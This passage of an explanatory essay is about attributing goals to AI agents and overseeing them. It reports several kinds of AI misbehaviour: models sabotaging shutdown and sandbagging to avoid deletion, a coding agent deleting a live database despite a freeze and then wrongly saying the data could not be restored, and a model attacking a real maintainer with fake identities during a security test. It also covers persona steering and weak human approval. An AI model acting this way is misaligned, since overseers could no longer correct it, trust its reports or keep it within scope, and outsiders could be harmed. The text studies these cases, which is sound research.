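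$$v = \bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}$$

Suppose a layer had two activations instead of thousands, and the trait was suspicion of changed bank details. If suspicious responses averaged (3, 5) and trusting ones (1, 5), the vector would be (2, 0). The second number, which might reflect that all the responses were about invoices, cancels out. An auditor could then monitor the first number, and expect trusting behaviour when it fell towards 1. To change the behaviour, an engineer adds a multiple of the vector at every token:

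$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

With *α* at 0.5, a trusting (1, 5) becomes (2, 5). *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this procedure to 53 traits, raising *α* in steps from 0 to 2.5 to see how behaviour changes.

Persona vectors help explain a result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving violent and deceptive advice in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin report that two teams traced this kind of change to persona vectors. Adding the vector produced the misaligned behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. Code examples could hardly have taught the model what to say about politics or dinner guests, so the dispositions behind its misaligned answers were probably already present and the training made them easier to trigger.

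Preferences can change along with the persona. Gilg and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin also discuss, found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model favours a task. In the default assistant persona, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it is strongly active for the phishing email. Attributing a single preference about phishing to the weights would therefore be wrong for one of the two personas.

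### Whole characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for structure among whole characters rather than single traits. Three open-weight models answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The most important direction runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers, and the models' ordinary behaviour lies near the consultants' end.

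The models stayed near that end during coding and other well-defined tasks. They drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own workings. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations within their normal range along this direction, the models gave fewer harmful responses without losing capability.

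### Three views compared

Beckmann and Butlin use these findings to propose two new units and compare them with the virtual instance. They write about minds, but the comparison also applies to whatever has the goals:

| View | What counts as one mind | Mechanism | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | one model's run through one conversation | attention to stored states | beliefs and plans stay the same when the persona changes |
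| Instance-persona | the part of that run in which one persona is active | persona vectors, with attention linking the model's replies | beliefs and preferences change together with the persona |
| Model-persona | the mechanisms that produce one persona, in all of a model's conversations | regions of activation that many instances share | regions have clear borders, and unconnected conversations settle in the same ones |

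Suppose an email pushes the payment model from a careful persona into a reckless one halfway through a task. On the virtual-instance view, one agent has changed character, much as the railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive after an iron rod passed through his brain. On the instance-persona view, a second agent has taken over. This view may be better for predicting the next payment, because the reckless persona has different preferences. But the reckless persona can still use everything stored under the careful one, so on this view it would start with another agent's memories and plans. To find out where a plan came from, an operator would do better to study the whole instance.

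On the model-persona view, an agent can extend across conversations. If the same reckless persona appeared in another customer's assistant, the two would be one agent. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a user who loses an account, starts again with the same model and coaxes out the character they were attached to. It is natural to say that the user has recovered that character. A drawback of the view is that no memory connects the two conversations, and the agent could believe something in one that contradicts what it believes in the other.

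This view also depends on personas having real borders, and the evidence for these is thin. Beckmann and Butlin point out that models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on advice about extreme sports developed very similar misaligned directions, which could mean that both were drawn to the same region. Another study found it hard to steer a conversation back once it had reached the "evil" region. But although a few directions explain most of the variation, that doesn't show that there are gaps between characters, just as latitude and longitude don't show where countries end. When Qwen came to describe itself as conscious, its activations moved steadily away from the assistant's, which is also what we would expect if characters shaded into one another. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely tethers models to the assistant persona, so even the best-supported region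 may not be very stable. A stricter test would be to push the activations a short way in many directions and check whether they return to the same few places on their own.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text by and about people requires representing what those people want. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, the goals a user encounters belong to the Assistant in roughly the way a character's goals in a novel belong to the character and not to the author.

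The account predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like whoever would have produced it. Someone who inserts security flaws unasked is probably malicious, but a person who does so on request is only following instructions. When researchers kept the code the same but added an explicit request for insecure code to the training examples, the broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone does not explain the misalignment.

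Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a system's goals belong to the Assistant. The model could be a neutral simulator with no goals, or it could have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. Between these extremes, it could contain a simple mechanism that chooses between personas. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, the model might learn to change persona whenever a user lost interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if no persona had that goal, and an auditor who studied the personas one by one would miss that goal.

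One experiment by Marks and colleagues shows preferences affecting what the model writes in the user's voice. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user flips a coin to decide what to ask. Heads meant a harmless probability question, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the same model before its later training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Perhaps something besides the Assistant has preferences, or perhaps the Assistant's preferences affect how the model writes other voices. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question.

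### Recognising a character

People can recognise a character without tracking any underlying mechanism. Loi compares readers who call an unfamiliar text "so Claude" with listeners who recognise David Gilmour's style in a guitar solo they have never heard. Another model or a human parodist can reproduce the style, and a conversation can continue after the style has gone, so a user's impression of meeting the same Claude again is poor evidence for any of the three views. It may not be evidence of a character either, since the user could be responding to the brand name or a few catchphrases. Loi proposes blind tests that remove both.

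The same gap affects goal attribution. If the provider replaced the firm's model with another that had the same manner, the clerk might not notice, even if the new model would handle a suspicious invoice quite differently.

### What a shutdown would threaten

Suppose the operator closes Thursday's payment instance before it makes the payment. If its goals belong to the weights, closing it doesn't threaten them, because the same weights are still running in other conversations. Only deleting or retraining the weights would threaten those goals. If the goals belong to the instance, closing it removes the only thing that had them. If they belong to a persona, they survive wherever the model still produces that persona.

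Whether the instance has a reason to resist also depends on what its goal is about. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, discusses "indexical" goals, which refer to the agent that has them. An instance that wants to stay running has an indexical goal, which the survival of its copies does not satisfy. If it instead wants the supplier to be paid, it loses nothing if another instance will pay tomorrow.

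*How to Count AIs* cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they were also told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The paper takes this as a sign that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. The result fits goals that belong to the weights better than goals that belong to the instance, because the instance would end either way. But the added words also made the shutdown sound more final and may have led the models to act out a familiar story about AI.

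*SurvAIval* (2026) tested a threat to the weights more directly. Agents taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. Other results are evidence against self-concern. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%).

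The building firm could look for the same difference in a simulation. It could tell the payment instance that the instance is about to be shut down, and in half the runs add that another instance will pay the invoice tomorrow. If the instance resisted only when nobody else would pay, its goal was probably the payment. If it resisted equally either way, and stopped when the operator promised to keep it running but not to pay the invoice, its goal would seem to be its own continuation.

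## Deployed systems: incidents, failures and human approval

The building firm could rerun a week of invoices as often as it liked, but investigators of a real-world failure usually have only one run to study, along with a log and the recollections of the people involved. They can still ask what the model, the scaffold, the tools and the people each contributed, and which goal best explains what happened.

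### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the application's live database in the second week, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and got it back.

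The model issued the destructive command, and the tool ran it on live data because Replit did not yet keep test and live databases apart. Lemkin had ordered the freeze, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and the scaffold did not enforce it. He had no chance to refuse this particular command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of test and live databases and a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code. With separate databases, the same model could have issued the same command and deleted only test data.

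Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, compared stating a rule in the prompt with enforcing it in software, using agents that handle trade documents under data-sharing contracts. When only the prompt stated the duty to protect certain fields, those fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When software enforced the duty at each tool call, the fields reached the model in none of the cases. However, the software protected only the fields that the rule named, and values elsewhere got through in all seven cases that tested this.

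When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing what looked like an empty database. This is weak evidence of what produced the command, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an upset customer, and had learned from many texts in which people explain their mistakes that way. The record fits a system that was trying to get the application working and gave the freeze too little weight. It also fits one whose scaffold had dropped the freeze instruction from the model's prompt. Lemkin's posts can't show which happened, because a customer doesn't see the full prompt that the scaffold composes.

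### A security test that reached outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had far better records of an incident in July 2026. Its staff were measuring how well agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

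Staff had set several of the conditions. They had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. They had also not built a monitor to watch the runs as they happened. In some runs, the instructions contained a mistake that made the task look impossible by permitted means. But UK AISI reports that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake only partly explains the behaviour.

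The scaffold periodically replaced the record of a long run with a summary. The institute's later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the summary misleadingly called real people "personas" and parts of the real environment a "sim". Later steps therefore started from an earlier error as if it were a fact, as the invoice assistant did with Monday's account number.

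The runs also did not stay as separate as the staff had intended. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. A public website thus served as shared memory between runs. An investigator who drew the boundary around a single run and its scaffold would have missed the source of some of that run's information.

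### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues then reran the incident, which nobody could do for Lemkin's database. They restarted from a summary made just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, with a simulator in place of the internet. They first replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test or that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for up to 50 turns per run.

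Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. So the attack could continue without the misleading words and despite evidence that the target was real. When the researchers instead stopped and asked the model about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications.

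These results narrow down what Mythos 5 was trying to do. If it had been trying to get the data without harming anyone, and had merely mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. The goal "get the data, unless told to leave this target alone" fits the replays better, though not perfectly. Nothing suggests that the model wanted to harm the maintainer for its own sake. The attack began after permitted approaches had failed, and UK AISI attributes it to the model's persistence at the task.

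There are two reasons for caution. First, the replays began when the plan was already far advanced, so they show more about how hard it was to stop an attack under way than about what started it. Second, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warned that a model's answers to questions may not reflect what guides it during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have the training details needed to test this.

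Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. In others it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the only route left must be the intended one. All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. For goal attribution, this means a log of the model's reasoning can contain a false belief that explains very little of its behaviour, because the attack would have gone ahead without it.

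### What newer models did

To find out whether other models would start such an attack, the institute built 100 simulated security challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for not doing so |
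|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Without the obstacles, GPT-5.5 would probably attack more often, while Opus 5.5 would probably keep refusing. Counting attacks doesn't reveal this difference, so an operator who gave both models better tools might be surprised by how often GPT-5.5 attacked.

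Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. Järviniemi and colleagues did not confidently attribute Anthropic's improvement to better alignment, because the newer models also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

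Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's findings, reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic partly credits better training for its newer models' improved behaviour. Anthropic has limited evidence for this, having reported in September that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

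The same September report gives a reason not to rely on any single rate. In Anthropic's own simulation, a security task with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, versus roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In the institute's scenarios, the two newer models reached the final stage of an attack in at most 1% of runs. The two tests counted different things, but the gap between their results is large enough that a claim like "Opus 5 rarely attacks outsiders" means little unless it specifies the scaffold, the task and the instructions.

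### A withdrawn claim about belief

Anthropic's September report covered four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation after further analysis and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

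Researchers showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the history of the run. These instances were much more likely than the original instance to recognise that the system was real. They all had the same weights, so the difference came from the accumulated record and the task. A goal or belief attributed to "Mythos 5" based on the incident would therefore be true of the original instance in its scaffold but false of many other instances.

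Two of the models also responded differently to similar edits. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it attacked significantly less often. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. The edits suggest that authorisation mattered to Opus 4.7's choice, whereas Mythos 5 gave little weight to whether its target was real. A description of the incidents alone would not show this difference, because in both a model attacked a real organisation while working on an assigned exercise. In all four cases Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task.

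Lee and Lee describe a separate incident that July, in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. They say OpenAI's report on the incident found that the scaffold and system prompt used in production can cut the measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

### How cases come to light

These cases became public because somebody investigated or complained. Lemkin had a large audience, whereas a customer who lost a smaller database and restored it the same evening would probably have told nobody. An approver's refusal of a bad command is also unlikely to make the news, so a collection of published incidents will make approvers look worse than they are.

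Counting incidents properly takes a lot of effort. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other incidents as severe. The search provides a denominator for an incident rate, which most incident reports lack, but it covers only Anthropic's tests and training, not its customers' use.

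Case reports also rarely compare what happens when one component changes and the rest stay the same. The institute could change the model and the summary because it had kept the transcripts and still had access to the models, but it could not rerun the maintainer's decision. A more trusting maintainer might have accepted the code, and the same model with the same goal would then have caused serious damage.

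### Tracing failures in multi-agent runs

When several models work together, even a complete log may not show which one caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models can identify the cause. It contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

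The definition of the decisive step is counterfactual. Let *τ* be the run, and let *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* replaced by a correct one. *Z* is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The responsible agent and decisive step are then the earliest pair whose correction would have saved the run:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)} \; t \quad \text{such that } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

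The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step only 14.2%. Models were better at finding the agent when given the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through the log step by step. Later methods did better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) had a model infer a hidden cause, imagine a correction and predict what would follow. It found the right step in 47% of runs from automatically generated systems, up from 17%, and in 29% of runs from hand-built ones, up from 12%. These results are from 2025, and current models may well do better.

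Even a perfect score would not measure how much each party contributed to a failure. In the invoice example, the sub-agent summarised the fraudster's email without a warning on Monday, and the clerk approved the payment on Thursday. If correcting either action would have kept the money safe, the definition assigns the failure to the sub-agent because its action came first. This rule is sensible for deciding where to repair a system, but it doesn't establish that the clerk contributed less. It also covers only agents' actions. The scaffold saved an unverified account number because a programmer had written it to do so, and a log divided into agents' turns may not record that decision.

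### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The very longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

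Anthropic estimated that, for agents other companies had built on its models, 73% of tool calls came from systems with some human involvement and 0.8% of actions were irreversible. It produced these estimates by having Claude read the tool calls, which can indicate that a person had a chance to intervene but not whether they were paying attention.

In a later post on Claude Code's permission system, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the requests they see. This rate alone doesn't show whether users check the requests, because a careful reviewer of a good agent would also approve nearly everything. Suppose the invoice assistant requests 100 payments, of which 8 would go to a fraudster. One clerk rejects two of the fraudulent payments, while another rejects two payments at random and stops 0.16 frauds on average. Both clerks approve 98% of the requests. The operator could tell the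 clerks apart only by knowing which requests were bad, for example by planting some false invoices.

### Whether approvers catch errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%, even though the evidence they needed was in the scans in front of them.

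The invoice clerk was worse off, because the screen showed a familiar name but not Monday's email. Lee and Lee describe a similar problem in their data-sharing system, where agents draft rules and people approve them. What a rule permits depends partly on a separate list of sensitive data. They tried 90 small edits, and 75 of them changed what the system allowed or required. Six of the 90 changed only the list. An automatic check that compared the old and new wording of the rules passed all six because the wording hadn't changed, and a person shown only that wording would have seen no change to object to.

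They therefore treat the approver as honest but with limited attention, and calculate that a system needs one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending on the workload. An operator who adds an approval step without such a calculation may create a backlog of requests awaiting approval.

In the institute's incident, people caught the malicious code. A maintainer refused it, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in a secure environment. They had an advantage over the clerk and the radiologists because nobody had presented the code to them as a trusted system's output. UK AISI still says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

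### Blame and the feeling of authorship

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest to the system, such as an approver, can shield the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

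"The clerk approved a fraud" is true but explains the £940 payment poorly, whoever must legally repay it. A firm that acted on that explanation would replace the clerk and leave the mail summaries, the memory file and the approval screen unchanged. Blame can also shift towards the model. A headline about a rogue AI would leave out the institute's decisions to allow internet access and switch off the filters, which the institute describes at length in its own report.

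The operators Elish describes get blamed for things they barely controlled. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, considers people who experience an agent's actions as their own. Its example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her decisions. She approves all its trades because they look like ones she would have made. When the agent starts exploiting less informed traders, she may see the trades without noticing anything she should stop, because they feel like her own competent strategy.

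The paper predicts that people will be slow to override a personalised agent that drifts into harm. It offers no data on this, relying instead on experiments in which people felt more responsible for an action when it had been easy to choose. It also notes that others have found that automation weakens the feeling of control. The prediction is plausible, but someone would need to test it by giving people agents personalised to different degrees and measuring when they step in.

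Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he automatically endorsed its contents. But a user who automatically approves an agent's output provides no check on it. So on their account, a user's approval protects other people less as the assistant comes closer to being part of the user's mind.

### Part of the agent, a check on it, or neither

The formal models don't settle whether the person who approves an agent's actions is part of the agent. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) treats a user and a computer as two agents, each part of the other's environment. This places the clerk outside the assistant, but only because the modeller started with two agents. Lee and Lee define the "author" of a rule as whoever makes it binding, regardless of who wrote the text. By that definition the clerk is the author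 of every payment, including those the clerk approved without looking at them. The definition helps assign authority, but it can't be used to tell whether the clerk influenced which payments went out.

The operator can test that influence in the same way as the rest of the system, for example by planting changed account numbers in a simulation of the firm. A clerk who telephones the supplier and stops payments to those accounts is a check on the model. The check works because the clerk has information that did not come through the assistant, and a goal that the assistant's output can't easily satisfy. The maintainer who refused the malicious code met both conditions.

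If a clerk approves every planted payment, the assistant needs the clerk's click to pay, but the click makes no difference to who gets the money. The clerk is therefore neither a check on the payments nor part of what selects them. Describing such a system as having "a human in the loop" is accurate but gives almost no information about what it will do.

Suppose the clerk has a limited weekly budget and approves local suppliers first. The firm's payments will favour local suppliers, although the model's requests do not. Anyone predicting the payments has to put the clerk inside the agent's boundary, because the preference is the clerk's. The same clerk can still be a check on the model when an account number changes. Whether an approver is part of the agent or a check on it therefore depends on the decision in question and on where one draws the boundary.

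The approver's role can also change without anyone intending it. If the scaffold records each refusal in the memory file, the model may start requesting payments to local suppliers first, and the clerk will have fewer requests to refuse. If the clerk then goes on holiday and a colleague approves everything, the payments will still favour local suppliers. An operator who looked only at the model's requests that week would attribute to the assistant a preference that started with the clerk.

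## Legal and institutional proposals for identifying and overseeing AI agents

After the £940 payment, the timber supplier could still demand its money from the building firm, and the bank might want to block whatever sent the payment request. The firm is easy to find, but it is less clear what the bank should block, because stopping one instance of the model would leave the false account number in the memory file for the next instance. Legal scholars and standards bodies have proposed several ways to identify AI agents, and the proposals differ in which part of the composite system counts as the agent.

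### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein separate two problems. The first, thin identity, is how to link an AI's action to a responsible human or organisation. The second, thick identity, is how to divide AI systems into lasting units that each have coherent goals.

In their example, set in 2030, someone lets an assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to look for connections. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's router. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the route. With thin identity, investigators would know whom each agent was working for, much as banks are required to know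 their customers. But people who fear a lawsuit have a reason to hide their link to an agent, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing someone's identity.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that thin identity is not enough. If a shop employee attacks a customer, the law can punish the employee as well as the shop, because often only the employee could have prevented the attack. Similarly, an operator may choose and supervise an AI agent carefully and still be unable to foresee its decisions. They therefore want the law to act on AI systems directly, by taking away money or permissions that those systems need. This requires the systems to change what they do when the consequences change, which is also how Kenton and colleagues define an agent, but it doesn't require them to have feelings.

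### Anna and Betty

*How to Count AIs* uses an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why such sanctions need thick identity. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents.

Now suppose that each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and will give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. To deter this pair, the law has to punish both whenever either does wrong, as if they were one agent. The twins have two bodies in both cases, so whether to punish them separately or together depends on how their goals are connected.

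A Brazilian court ordered two identical twins to each pay support for the same child, because a DNA test could not show which of them was the father and neither would admit to it. The order removed the benefit of staying silent if the brothers were protecting each other, but if they weren't, it made one of them pay for his brother's child.

The argument is sound but incomplete. A sanction must fall on the right unit to deter it, and that unit must also receive information about the sanction. If the building firm cut the mail-reading sub-agent's computing budget after the fraud, the main model could respond only if the scaffold included information about the cut in the model's prompt.

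But AI systems may lack the stable goals that each twin has from the start. A model's preferences can change with its persona, and an instance may have no goals beyond its current task. In that case, no way of dividing the system would make sanctions work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that nobody can yet sort AI systems into units with coherent goals, so they propose creating conditions in which such units would form.

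### A company run by AI

One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but its owners would have to disclose their identities.

The AI system in charge would hold a private key, a secret code for signing the company's actions. It could also issue tokens that give sub-agents narrower powers, for example letting one inspect network settings but not change them, and another spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the token against a public registry, without working out which instance had signed. Anything properly signed would count as the company's act.

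This design would solve the thin problem fairly directly, because every signed action can be traced to a company and then to its owners. The owners could lose their investment, and a court could pursue their other assets if they had underfunded the company or used it to hide fraud. Since an agent with something to hide would not register voluntarily, *How to Count AIs* proposes that the law eventually require AI agents that take significant actions to register, and require businesses to check that they have.

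Arbel, Goldstein and Salib offer two arguments that an A-corp would also develop a thick identity. The first concerns incentives. Almost any goal takes resources, especially computing power, and the A-corp would hold them. A manager that shared its key with a system that had other goals could lose them all. Suppose one instance has been told to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the other compare taxi prices but not buy a ticket.

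The second argument is that selection should favor companies that act as if they had one set of goals. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong system, and rival systems will then spend the company's money on conflicting projects until it can't pay for computing power.

### Would coherent units form?

The incentive argument works only for a manager that cares about the company's future. The Istanbul instance may care only about booking one flight, in which case the threat of a fine next year gives it no reason to behave once the flight is booked. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib built an interactive simulation in which language models change their decisions as the legal penalties change, which is some evidence that models respond to penalties described in a prompt. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning about questionnaires applies here too, since a model may weigh a penalty differently during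 a long task.

Limited liability weakens the incentive further. Suppose a dishonest scheme would earn an A-corp £2,000 and do £50,000 of damage, with a 20% chance that a court makes the company pay. A rich company would expect to lose £10,000 and should refuse. A company with £5,000 would have £7,000 after the scheme, and could not lose more than that:

$$0.2 \times 50{,}000 = 10{,}000 > 2{,}000, \qquad 0.2 \times 7{,}000 = 1{,}400 < 2{,}000$$

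So the scheme is worthwhile for the poorer company. *How to Count AIs* would let courts pursue the owners of underfunded companies. That could work, but it would deter people, which requires only thin identity. A minimum capital requirement would do more to keep the incentive on the AI managers.

Selection favours companies that stay solvent, which they can do without being coherent. Human firms can last for decades with departments that work against each other. If courts rarely catch fraud, selection can also favour companies that are coherent but fraudulent. Selection also needs variety, but many A-corps might run on the same few models. Reid and colleagues warn that a flaw in one specification can repeat across every instance made from it, so the companies might fail together.

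Another worry is that an A-corp would give resources to an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can see and confiscate what a registered company owns. They also expect other A-corps to defend a legal order that they profit from. This second reply is weaker because it assumes that the other A-corps already have coherent, law-abiding goals.

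They also concede that owners might not tolerate managers with projects of their own, and could withdraw the money and close the company. If owners did this routinely, the surviving companies would pursue their owners' goals. That might be good, but it would make the A-corp much more like an ordinary firm that uses AI.

### Keeping responsibility with people and firms

Many legal scholars would stop at thin identity. *How to Count AIs* quotes Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems help or harm someone. It also cites Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who argue that technical and commercial arrangements already restrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy the agents. Lynn LoPucki would go further and ban algorithms from running businesses, because he expects such businesses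 to be useful mostly for crime. Reid and colleagues consider dismissal and liability inapplicable to agents with transient identities. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions and for the limits on it.

This view is more convincing for the invoice assistant. The building firm can change the payment limit, the memory file and the approval screen, and it bears the loss if it doesn't. Fining the assistant would indirectly take money from the same firm. The argument for direct sanctions is stronger when an agent runs for months, holds its own money and makes decisions that its owner could not reasonably supervise.

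The system of keys and tokens is useful whether or not the assistant is a legal person. The building firm could have given its mail-reading sub-agent a token that let it summarise messages but not change bank details. The sub-agent would then have needed someone else's authority to enter the false account number in the file.

### Identifiers for instances

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a form of thin identity that does not require creating new companies. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and can be used to find its maintenance record. An AI ID would contain a unique identifier for one instance and information such as safety test results, past incidents or the instance that created it.

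Much of the proposal sets rules for deciding what counts as a new instance. A user who reopens a saved conversation would keep the old ID. If a user asks for a second version of a reply and continues both conversations, each branch would get its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. A combination of instances would have an ID linked to those of its parts. But a provider can't detect a combination that a customer assembles on its own computers, as the building firm did with its scaffold.

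The links are meant to help investigators. Suppose a person's agent starts sub-agents with several providers and has them make scam calls. If the telephone company records the ID behind each call, the police can follow the links to the first agent and its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID could let someone act against one harmful agent, just as a computer's process numbers let an administrator stop one program without stopping the rest.

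These links would not explain Thursday's payment, because Monday's mail reader did not create the instance that made it. The two instances were connected only through the memory file, and *IDs for AI Systems* leaves memory out of its working definition of an instance. The paper does suggest that an ID could include a system's external memory, but an investigator would also need to know which instance wrote each entry.

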